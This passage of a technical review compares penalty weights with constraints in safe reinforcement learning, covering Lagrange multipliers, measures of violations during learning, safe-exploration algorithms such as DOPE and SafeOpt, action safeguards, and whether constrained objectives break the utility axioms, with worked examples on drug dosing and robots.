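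RCPO looks much better than the fixed weights on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, but the weights tested were very far apart. On Swimmer, torque was 32.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.4% with a weight of 100, and no weights in between were tested. RCPO was slightly over the limit on three robots. On Walker2d, an agent with no penalty met the limit and got more than five times RCPO's reward. Since the limit could be met there without a penalty, the multiplier should have fallen to zero. Perhaps it rose early in training and pushed the robot into a poor gait from which it never recovered. The experiment supports the claim that a good weight is hard to guess, but it is weaker evidence that an adjusted multiplier beats a carefully tuned weight.

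Ramirez and colleagues measured the tuning effort outside reinforcement learning. In their first experiment, a small network had to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. They searched for a fixed penalty by bisection, trying the geometric mean of the remaining range's endpoints each time, and stopped once the density was within one percentage point of 50%.

| Run | Penalty | Active connections |
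|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They argue that a multiplier method can do the same job in one run, and each of its runs took only 1.6% longer than one with a fixed penalty. Replacing seven runs with one is a real saving, but this example overstates it. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the second run already satisfied the limit with no visible loss. The seventh was half a percentage point over the limit. The search took seven runs only because they wanted to land close to 50%, whether above or below.

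In their second experiment, the constraint conflicts with accuracy. A simple classifier sorts 400 points, half in each class, but its average predicted probability for class 0 must be at least 70%. They tried 0 and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier.

None of the penalties brought the average within a percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest, from 0 to 1, left it between 50% and 54%, and the next, 2.15, raised it to 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier met the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes and reached an accuracy of 84%. With a step size of 0 the multiplier never changed, and with the next four it grew too slowly to meet the target within 10,000 iterations.

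The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the grid's 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer sweep might well find a penalty that works. The experiment therefore shows that the useful penalties occupy a narrow range, while almost any step size above a minimum works. It doesn't show that fixed penalties fail on this problem. A positive step size that is too small also fails recognisably, because the multiplier is still moving when training stops, whereas an agent with a bad penalty can converge to the wrong answer with no such sign.

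Developers of language models can use the same loop. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximise helpfulness minus λ times harm, adjusting λ according to the measured harm. Ramirez and colleagues warn that with a fixed weight, a model that must never give an unsafe answer may still give a few in return for slightly more helpfulness. Adjusting λ based on average harm over many prompts doesn't rule this out either.

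### Penalties with guarantees

Many proofs for primal-dual methods apply to the average over all the policies produced in training, so violations by some policies can cancel against slack in others. The robot with η = 5 would pass such a test perfectly. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, add that averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not, in general, give a meaningful policy to deploy. They drop the multiplier and subtract a penalty on the squared excess:

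β·max(J_c − d, 0)²

Their guarantee covers the last policy, which comes within a chosen tolerance of both the best value and the limit. It requires a smooth, convex constraint and the existence of a policy that meets the limit, but that policy need not be strictly below it. The proof is for problems with finitely many states and actions, and the objective is to spread the agent's visits evenly over them rather than to earn a reward. They also ran tests on two continuous control tasks, which the proof doesn't cover.

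A penalty of β times the squared excess over the limit leaves a small violation. The penalty's effective weight is 2β times the excess, and training settles where this weight is roughly equal to the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, so the final excess is about λ*/(2β).

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises the agent before it reaches the limit. The penalty is a *log barrier*, −(1/τ)·log(d − J_c), where τ is now a constant that sets how late the barrier acts. Its effective weight is 1/(τ·(d − J_c)), where d − J_c is the remaining slack. Once the slack falls below 1/τ², a straight line of slope τ replaces the logarithm, so the penalty stays finite if the agent crosses the limit. A little algebra gives the robot's best speed under each penalty.

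| Penalty | Best speed | Cost (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared excess, β = 10 | 0.544 | 0.296 |
| Squared excess, β = 100 | 0.505 | 0.255 |
| Log barrier, τ = 10 | 0.410 | 0.168 |
| Log barrier, τ = 100 | 0.490 | 0.240 |

Yang and colleagues prove that the barrier's value differs from the constrained optimum by at most 1/τ for each constraint, plus a term for a bonus they add to encourage exploration near the limit. Without the bonus, the robot loses 0.090 of its reward at τ = 10, within the bound of 0.1. They also report far fewer violations in their experiments.

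Their case against ordinary multipliers is partly overstated. They describe the penalty as zero until the agent breaks the limit, which is true at the start of training if λ begins at zero. But in the worked example above, λ was still 1.5 and then 1.222 while the robot was under its limit. Their complaint that a multiplier reacts late is sounder. A barrier avoids that delay but depends on measuring the cost accurately. At τ = 100 the robot's margin is only 0.01, so underestimating its cost by slightly more than that would put it over the limit.

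## Harm during learning

A weight or a threshold determines which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy, and the ones it tries first can harm people. Suppose a doctor has set a toxicity threshold of 0.25 but does not know that the high dose has a toxicity of 0.40. To estimate that toxicity to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the doctor has to give the dose to about 370 patients, and about 150 of them will suffer the serious toxic effect. Using a perfectly chosen weight instead of a threshold would not reduce the harm done in making this estimate.

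Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for CMDPs ensure safety only at convergence and may exceed the limit before then. The cost rate measures the harm done during learning but does not limit it.

### Violations that cancel

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two ways to add up violations over a period of learning. If π_k is the agent's policy in episode k, then over K episodes

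signed violation = sum of (J_c(π_k) − d)
excess violation = sum of max(J_c(π_k) − d, 0)

Suppose a clinic treats patients in groups and changes its dosing policy after each group. The probability of toxicity alternates between 0.45 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.25.

| Group | Probability of toxicity | Signed violation | Excess violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
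| 3 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Total after 100 groups | – | 0 | 10 |

By the signed measure, this clinic has no net violation, although every second group was well over the limit. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit total harm, because with ten patients in each group, the clinic harms 250 people on average, exactly as many as it would with a constant toxicity of 0.25. But if the limit is meant to protect each group, the caution shown to group 2 doesn't make up for the harm to group 1.

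The difference affects what researchers can prove. Efroni and colleagues studied four algorithms for a CMDP with unknown rewards, costs and transition probabilities. For the two that solve a linear program before each episode, the total excess violation over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. If the total is 2√K, for example, it is 20 after 100 episodes and 200 after 10,000, so the average per episode falls from 0.2 to 0.02. For the other two, which adjust a Lagrange multiplier, they could bound only the signed violation. That bound still allows the agent to alternate forever between exceeding the limit and staying below it, like the clinic.

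They left open whether multiplier methods could do better. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that they can. Their algorithm borrows from the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the size of the violation to the usual multiplier. Its excess violation grows in proportion to √K, again up to logarithmic factors, and so does its *regret*, the total reward lost by not following the best feasible policy from the start. (Regret can cancel too, because an agent that breaks the limit may earn more than any feasible policy.)

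Choosing the policy at random is another, simpler way to remove cancellation. The algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) rotates through several policies, some of which may exceed the limit. To bound the excess, the paper replaces the rotation with a random draw before each episode. If the clinic tossed a coin for each group in this way, every group would have an expected toxicity of 0.25, and the excess violation would be 0. On average, half the groups would still get the policy with a toxicity of 0.45. The coin toss is more equal, since nobody can say beforehand which groups will be worse off, but it doesn't reduce the harm. So even the stricter measure depends on whether one calculates the risk before or after the draw.

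### What an agent has to know beforehand

An agent with no prior knowledge of harm can't be sure of avoiding it. For example, an untested drug might cure patients in one clinic and kill them in another that is otherwise identical. Until somebody takes the drug, the clinics' records look the same, so an agent that would eventually try it in the first clinic would also try it in the second. An agent that is safe in both must never try it, which leaves patients in the first clinic without the cure. For this reason, Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

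An agent that lacks such knowledge can at best keep the total harm down. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, do this for limits on single steps. They call an action safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. Their algorithm starts by treating every action as possibly safe and rules actions out as evidence of harm accumulates. It needs no known safe policy, only that one exists. The violation is the sum of the excesses at all steps, so low costs at one step can't offset high costs at another. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, it is at most of the order of

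H·√(S·A·K) + S²·A·H²

again leaving out logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and taking the unstated constant as 1, this comes to 210,000 after 10,000 episodes. That is no guarantee at all, since the agent has taken only 100,000 steps by then and no step can add more than 1. After a million episodes, the bound is 300,000 over 10 million steps, or at most 0.03 per step on average.

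The bound is much better when the unsafe actions are clearly unsafe. If costs differ from the limit by a fixed gap, the total violation grows only as a power of log K. Zuo and colleagues also find that a constraint can make the task easier to learn, because ruling out actions may remove sources of randomness in the reward. But they prove that the difficulty of telling safe from unsafe actions is unavoidable.

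### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

To stay within the limit from the first episode, an agent needs something safe to do in the meantime. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume that it has a *baseline policy* whose expected cost d_b is known and below the threshold d. DOPE, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, then works as follows:

1. Follow the baseline for a fixed number of episodes and record what happens.
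2. Estimate the reward, cost and transition probabilities of every action in every state, each with a margin of error.
3. Raise the estimated costs and rewards by amounts that depend on those margins.
4. Find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the threshold.
5. Follow it for one episode, update the estimates and return to step 2.

The adjusted values in step 3 are

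pessimistic cost = estimated cost + e + H·q
optimistic reward = estimated reward + (3H·e + H²·q)/(d − d_b)

Here e is the margin of error for the action's reward and cost, and q is the margin for its transition probabilities. Both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n once the agent has tried the action n times. The agent therefore treats a little-tried action as both more harmful and more rewarding than estimated from the data, which gives it a reason to try the action but lets it do so only rarely. In step 4, the agent may also assume the most favorable plausible transition probabilities, which is the second source of optimism. This could make a policy look safer than it is, and the H·q in the pessimistic cost is just large enough to compensate.

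In the three-dose example, suppose the low dose is the baseline, with a known toxicity of 0.05, the threshold is 0.25, and the agent will treat 100,000 patients. Each patient is a one-step episode with no transitions to learn, so q drops out. For a 95% guarantee, DOPE's formula gives e = 6.17/√n. The first phase lasts until twice the baseline's margin is no more than d − d_b = 0.20, which takes about 3,800 patients on the low dose. The low dose's pessimistic cost is then about 0.15.

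A dose that nobody has tried has a pessimistic cost of 6.17, far more than any probability can be. If the agent gives it to a fraction p of patients, the constraint requires

0.15·(1 − p) + 6.17·p ≤ 0.25

so p can be at most 1.7%, or about one patient in 60. Even if the new dose poisoned everyone who took it, overall toxicity would stay below 7%. A doctor who simply used the fact that no dose can harm more than 100% of patients could have given it to 21% of them from the start. The formula is meant for problems with many steps, where such shortcuts are harder to find, but the example shows how much slack a general-purpose bound can leave. And, as with any limit on an average, DOPE's limit doesn't protect the one patient in 60 who gets the untried dose.

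Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy DOPE uses is feasible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is of the order of S·H³·√(A·K)/(d − d_b) and the first phase lasts about S²·A·H⁴/(d − d_b)² episodes, where d − d_b is the baseline's margin below the threshold. Halving this margin doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

In one of the small simulated problems used to test DOPE, a wireless device has to keep its media buffer from running empty, but it may use the fast connection for only 5 of its 10 steps on average. The baseline policy used it for only 1. DOPE never exceeded the limit, while one of Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms learned faster but exceeded it substantially. With 21 buffer levels and two actions, the formula for the length of DOPE's first phase gives about 550,000 episodes before the agent tries anything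 new. That delay is acceptable when sending data packets but would be unworkable when treating patients.

Too much pessimism can make learning much slower. OptPess-LP, the algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), also repeats a known safe policy until its estimates are good enough, but it is optimistic only about rewards. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it stayed within the limit but repeated the safe policy for so long that its regret was still growing linearly after the growth of DOPE's regret had slowed.

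### Where the safe start comes from

DOPE takes the baseline policy as given, whereas Vignola and colleagues derive it from a rough model of how the system moves, such as a simulator, and a known bound on the model's error. Their method requires that at least one policy satisfy the limit with some margin under every system the bound allows. The algorithm draws many random systems consistent with the model and the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. If one of these systems is close to the real one, the accepted policy is safe in the real system too.

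The proof requires enough draws to make that likely. A single draw is close with probability at least exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ)), where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the model's error, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With B = 1 and φ = 1, 95% confidence takes 59 draws for a system with two state variables and nearly 10 million for a system with ten. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer draws work in practice, including on a real robot. With fewer draws than the bound requires, the evidence for safety comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

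Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, train the agent on many simulated versions of a task, where violating the safety constraints does no harm. The agent learns one policy that satisfies the constraints in every version with a margin, plus a collection of near-optimal policies for particular versions. In the real world, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in better ones, so that every policy it uses satisfies the constraints with high probability.

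To come within ε of the best return, the agent needs a number of real trials proportional to 1/ε² and to a measure of how varied the tasks are. For comparable methods that learn a model from scratch, the number is also proportional to 1/ε², but multiplied by a factor that grows with the numbers of states and actions. An earlier method by Ni and Kamgarpour, which learns no model, needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100 and 1/ε⁶ is a million, before other factors. The reduction in trials and the safety both depend on the real task resembling the simulated ones. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the new method in a grid world, where they could ensure this resemblance.

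### Working outwards from a safe action

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) deals with a simpler problem, which has no states and only one decision to make repeatedly. One example is choosing electrode settings for stimulating an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting may be painful. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting x with the highest average response f(x), but every setting it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, so unlike DOPE, it can't offset a risky choice with safe ones.

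SafeOpt must start with at least one safe setting. It also assumes that similar settings have similar effects. Formally, f must be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, and L must be known. The algorithm uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates f at each setting from measurements of nearby settings and gives a margin of error.

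Suppose a stimulator has settings 1 to 10, h is 2, and f changes by at most 0.5 from one setting to the next. So far, SafeOpt has certified settings 1 to 5.

| Setting | Interval for the response | Could be the best | Could certify another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 to 2.9 | No | No |
| 2 | 2.6 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 3 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2.9 to 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |

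A setting could be the best if the top of its interval is at least 3.1, the highest of the intervals' lower ends. Trying it could certify another setting if the top of its interval, minus 0.5 for each step to setting 6, is at least 2. This gives 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 for setting 4 and 3.4 − 1.5 = 1.9 for setting 3. SafeOpt tries setting 5, which has the widest interval of the settings with a "yes" in either column.

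If the result narrows that interval to 3.6 to 4.4, the response at setting 6 must be at least 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. The guaranteed minimum is 2.6 at setting 7 and 2.1 at setting 8, but only 1.6 at setting 9, so this one trial adds three settings to the safe set. If the response could actually change by 1.5 per setting, the trial would justify adding only setting 6, and the response at setting 8 could be as low as −0.9. SafeOpt can therefore certify a harmful setting if L is wrong, without any warning in the data.

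Some popular variants avoid L altogether, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes, and rely on the Gaussian process's intervals. Those intervals have assumptions of their own. Sui and colleagues' proof sets their half-width at √β standard deviations, with

β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ)

where B bounds how irregular f can be, γ measures how much t trials could reveal, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. On the tenth trial, with δ = 0.05 and γ as low as 1, the interval extends more than 200 standard deviations to either side. An agent with such intervals would hardly ever leave its starting point. Narrower ones make the method usable, but the theorem no longer covers it.

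The original algorithm maximises the same function that it must keep above a safety limit. This suits movie recommendations, another of Sui and colleagues' tests, better than drugs, which can work well and still be toxic. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adds separate safety functions, each with its own limit. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still has to start from parameters known to be safe, and uses Lipschitz continuity to extend that set.

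Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on records of 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats, covering 126 configurations. SafeOpt explored a large share of the configurations it could safely reach and made very few unsafe choices, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose an unsafe configuration. But they had fitted SafeOpt's statistical model to data from the same kind of stimulation, and a clinician with a new type of implant would have to guess at the model.

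Caution also permanently rules out some good choices. Suppose the stimulator had 20 settings, and the response fell below 2 at setting 9 but climbed to 6 at setting 20. SafeOpt would never try setting 20, because it could never certify setting 9 or anything beyond it. Its guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach by certified steps. Sui and colleagues point out that no other algorithm with the same knowledge and precision could certify a setting beyond that reach either. Other losses are avoidable. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), SafeOpt enlarges the safe set in every direction, even towards settings already known to be worse, while an alternative called ITL expands it only towards settings that might be the best.

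### Replacing unsafe actions

If designers know in advance which actions are safe in each state, they can add a *safeguard* that replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The agent can explore freely from the first step, but somebody has to work out the safe actions, usually from a model of the system. An action counts as safe only if the agent can stay safe indefinitely after taking it. The analysis also assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which makes the nearest one unique.

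A safeguard can prevent harm but also make it harder for an agent to learn. Suppose a robot can safely move at speeds up to 3, and its best speed is 2. If the agent proposes 5, 8 or 20, the safeguard lowers the speed to 3, so the reward is the same each time. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. An agent that proposes 8 gets no more reward for proposing 7, so it may never learn to slow down to 2.

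The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the safeguard intervenes:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 0.5, a proposal of 8 incurs a penalty of 12.5 and a proposal of 5 incurs a penalty of 2. The agent now has a reason to lower its proposal to 3, and from there the ordinary reward leads it to 2. The constraint thus reintroduces a weight, but this weight penalizes the safeguard's interventions rather than harm, so a badly chosen w can spoil the agent's performance without making it unsafe.

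Designers can treat the safeguard as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or build it into the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce identical updates for a common class of algorithms with randomised policies, but they differ when policies are deterministic. Suppose the safeguard replaces proposals of 8 and 7 with the same action. If the safeguard is in the policy, the algorithm correctly calculates that moving from 8 to 7 changes nothing, and learning stalls. If it is in the environment, the agent has to discover this from experience, and errors in its estimates may happen to push it in a useful direction.

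In tests on four simulated tasks (a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles and a building's energy use), the deterministic agents generally did worse with the safeguard in the policy, and some training runs failed. Adding a penalty fixed this. The best version with a penalty matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These comparisons use the best of four values of w, from 0.1 to 2, for each method. On the pendulum, larger values made the deterministic agent with the safeguard in its environment perform much worse. In the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, every form of penalty made the randomised agents slightly worse.

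## Arguments for and against making risk a constraint

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, they proposed that researchers adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. Ramirez and colleagues later made a similar case for deep learning in general. An older view from rational choice theory conflicts with both proposals. It holds that anyone with coherent preferences over risky outcomes already gives risk some weight against reward, even if they have never written that weight down.

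### Checking a weight before training

Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check, before training, which weight matches a requirement such as "at most one collision in ten episodes". Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight means nothing by itself, because it converts between quantities that may have different units, and that designers with several requirements have to choose all the weights together. They also argue that a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size for a Lagrange multiplier only affects how well the intended problem is solved.

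A constraint is easier to specify than a penalty when the requirement is stated as a level of harm. If people say instead that a collision is as bad as fifty undelivered parcels, the penalty weight is w = 50, and finding the matching threshold would take a training run. Setting a threshold also doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model can meet its limit on the training data and break it on new data. They reply that penalties have the same weakness, which seems right. But the constraint's advantage is then only that the designer knows what level of harm the agent was supposed to reach.

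Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight doesn't account for harm during training, even if the final policy is safe. They propose stating the requirement as a constraint and exploring without breaking it. Only the second part addresses their objection, and they acknowledge that the CMDP framework doesn't explain how to do it. Methods that satisfy the constraint while exploring, such as DOPE, need a known safe policy or comparable prior knowledge.

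### Whether safety levels off

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm separate without setting a limit on either. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because they think there is usually a point beyond which reducing the measured harm no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the constraint's threshold marks that point.

Lowering a cost may stop making the agent safer at some point, depending on what the cost measures. A robot that passes two metres from a vase is hardly safer than one that passes one metre from it, so a cost based on distance can level off. A cost that counts broken vases does not, because breaking one a week is better than breaking two, and breaking none is better still. Safety Gym counts unsafe steps, and nothing in the simulated world changes when the count reaches the limit of 25.

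Ray and colleagues' scoring rules fit poorly with saturation. If two agents both meet the limit and earn the same return, the rules rank the one with the lower cost rate higher. Ray and colleagues defend using the cost rate partly by arguing that equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk. If that is true, the tenth unsafe step is as bad as the thirtieth, which is the assumption behind a fixed weight. One could answer that saturation applies only to the finished policy, but a vase broken during training is as much a loss as one broken afterwards.

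### What an auditor can check

Ramirez and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that constraints make developers more accountable. A model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so outsiders can test and dispute the claim that it does, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. In one of their examples, a classifier is supposed to treat two groups equally, but its developers accept a small gap between the groups in return for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

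The argument is good, but it supports publishing a limit more than training with one. Developers can train with a penalty, publish a limit on the model's harm, and let an auditor test the finished model against it. Ramirez and colleagues agree that the harm of a penalised model can be measured, but are concerned that nobody has stated a level to compare it with. A sentence in a specification would fix that. Auditors can also check the penalty's weight, since Knox and colleagues were able to work out from published driving rewards how many crashes would be acceptable under those rewards.

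Testing whether a system meets a risk limit can also take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes on at most one trip in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million trips without a crash. The system either meets the limit or doesn't, but when disasters are rare, testing may not show which soon enough to be useful.

### Moving a limit to a new task

Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies in any factory, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar claim about thresholds, which have the same units as the harm they limit, but they don't test it by moving a threshold from one task to another.

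The claim is easiest to defend for outright bans. Suppose each use of a shortcut causes one collision, and the penalty for a collision is 5 parcels. The penalty keeps the robot off the shortcut in a town where the shortcut gains it 3 parcels, but not in a town where the gain is 8. A ban on collisions works in both. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the same contrast between punishments and constraints that an agent has learned from examples.

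A limit above zero is harder to reuse in a new setting. If a robot delivers 10 parcels per episode, a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode allows one collision per 100 parcels. If episodes in the new town last for 100 parcels, the same limit allows only one collision per 1,000, so the designer has to rescale it. The weight can stay the same as long as a collision is still as bad as the same number of undelivered parcels.

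Learned constraints have a further problem. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses records of what experts do to infer the limits they keep to (reviewed by Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods approximate the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the system can no longer avoid failure, rather than the smaller set of failures themselves, such as hitting a wall. The tube depends on how the system moves.

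For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared. Good drivers never get closer than 25 metres to a wall at that speed, so an algorithm trained on their driving learns a constraint that forbids doing so. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the wall, it satisfies the learned constraint but is certain to crash.

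Learned rewards face similar difficulties. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from one expert can transfer to slightly different dynamics, and that a reward learned from at least two experts can transfer to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. The case for transfer is therefore strong when a person writes down a ban, but much weaker when an algorithm infers the constraint or the limit is an average.

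Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only where a requirement is non-negotiable. For soft preferences and harms with no clear threshold, they recommend penalties or multi-objective methods. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves the hardest question to the designer. Patients accept some toxicity in return for relief, for example, so the designer has to decide whether toxicity is negotiable before the argument for a constraint can apply.

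### The axioms behind a single reward

The case for one objective rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that a single reward can express any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *lotteries*, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible history of what happens and what the agent does. The hypothesis holds if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

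- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
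- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that they are equivalent to maximising the average of some utility. The fifth allows the agent to collect that utility step by step. If h is what follows event t, then

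value of t followed by h = r(t) + γ(t) × value of h

where r(t) is an ordinary reward that doesn't depend on the past.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain how to build the utility. The best outcome has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. For any other outcome, the person compares having it for certain with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's value is the p at which the person is indifferent between the two.

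The same procedure gives a weight for the dosing example. Suppose a patient thinks a drug with no effect is exactly as good as one with a 60% chance of benefit alone and a 40% chance of toxicity alone. Then 0.6 − 0.4w = 0, so w = 1.5. (This assumes that when benefit and toxicity occur together, their values add.) This weight is just above 10/7, so the low dose is better for this patient than the high one. The designer can work out w from a patient's answer instead of guessing it.

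Patients may give different or inconsistent answers. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the psychological evidence that people's choices depart from the axioms, but reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. This reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who can learn people's goals only from what they say and do. The preferences of someone who can't compare a collision with any number of parcels don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem provides no weight for trading one against the other.

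Another argument for a single objective is practical. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* challenges the reward hypothesis but still advises researchers to prioritize simpler problems. Primal-dual algorithms train on a single combined reward, so better methods for one reward also help with constraints.

### How a limit on average harm breaks the axioms

Bowling and colleagues show that the preferences expressed by a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can violate the independence and continuity axioms. Their example uses four abstract histories, but an example with three treatments and a toxicity limit of 0.25 shows the same violations.

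| Treatment | Benefit | Toxicity | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | Yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.55 | 0.30 | No |
| Half B, half C | 0.45 | 0.20 | Yes |

If all patients receive the same treatment, A is preferred to B, because both are within the risk limit and A helps more patients. If half the patients receive C, B is preferred for the other half, because only the mixture of C with A exceeds the limit.

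To see why this is odd, suppose a coin decides the treatment. On heads the patient gets C, and on tails the patient gets whichever of A and B the doctor has chosen. The doctor's choice matters only on tails, where A is the better treatment by the doctor's own standard, yet the limit requires B. This can't happen with a fixed weight, because A's advantage over B is 0.20 − 0.20w, and mixing each with C halves that advantage without changing its sign.

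The reversal can also lead the doctor to change plans. Once the coin has landed on tails, a doctor who applies the limit only to the remaining choice will switch to A. If every doctor does so, average toxicity rises to 0.30. To stay within the limit, the doctor must still account for a risk that this patient no longer faces. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), these violations explain two oddities of CMDPs: the best policy may have to be random, and it may depend on where episodes start.

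Continuity fails with the same treatments. B ranks between A and C, since A is better and C is not allowed. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But if even one patient in a million gets C and the rest get A, toxicity is 0.2500001, and the mixture ranks below B. If no patients get C, the mixture is A, which ranks above B. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as B to the doctor.

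Some composite objectives also violate these axioms, so the axioms do not support all of them. One example is mean minus k times variance, with k = 0.3. The earlier coin toss that pays 0 or 10 scores −2.5, so the agent prefers a certain 0. If each option is mixed evenly with a certain payment of 10, the certain 0 becomes a toss between 0 and 10, which scores −2.5, and the original toss becomes a 75% chance of 10, which scores 1.875. The agent's preference is now reversed. A fixed penalty for each harmful event never causes such a reversal, and neither does exponential utility.

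### Rules and preferences

A defender of constraints can answer that the axioms describe preferences, while a limit is often a rule. The authorities set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and a driver does as well as possible within it without believing that 51 would be catastrophic. Similarly, an ethics committee may give a doctor a maximum toxicity rate without claiming that patients' welfare changes abruptly at that rate. The committee can't observe how each doctor weighs benefit against harm, but it can count toxic reactions, which is a good enough reason to set a limit.

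This answer works for an agent that must follow someone else's rule, but the same question then applies to the people who wrote the rule. A committee with coherent preferences would compare the likely results of different limits and choose the best, which requires some idea of how much benefit is worth how much harm. The answer is least convincing when designers set a limit for their own system, because the reversals are then their own.

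Whether the reversal is sensible also depends on what the limit is for. If A, B and C were factories sharing a cap on pollution, it would be sensible, because whatever C emits reduces what the others may emit. Toxicity is harder to treat as a shared budget. A patient on tails does not benefit from getting a less effective treatment to offset the dangerous one given to others. If the committee instead applied the limit to each treatment separately, it would forbid C, and neither mixture would be available.

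### Arbitrary lines and missing harms

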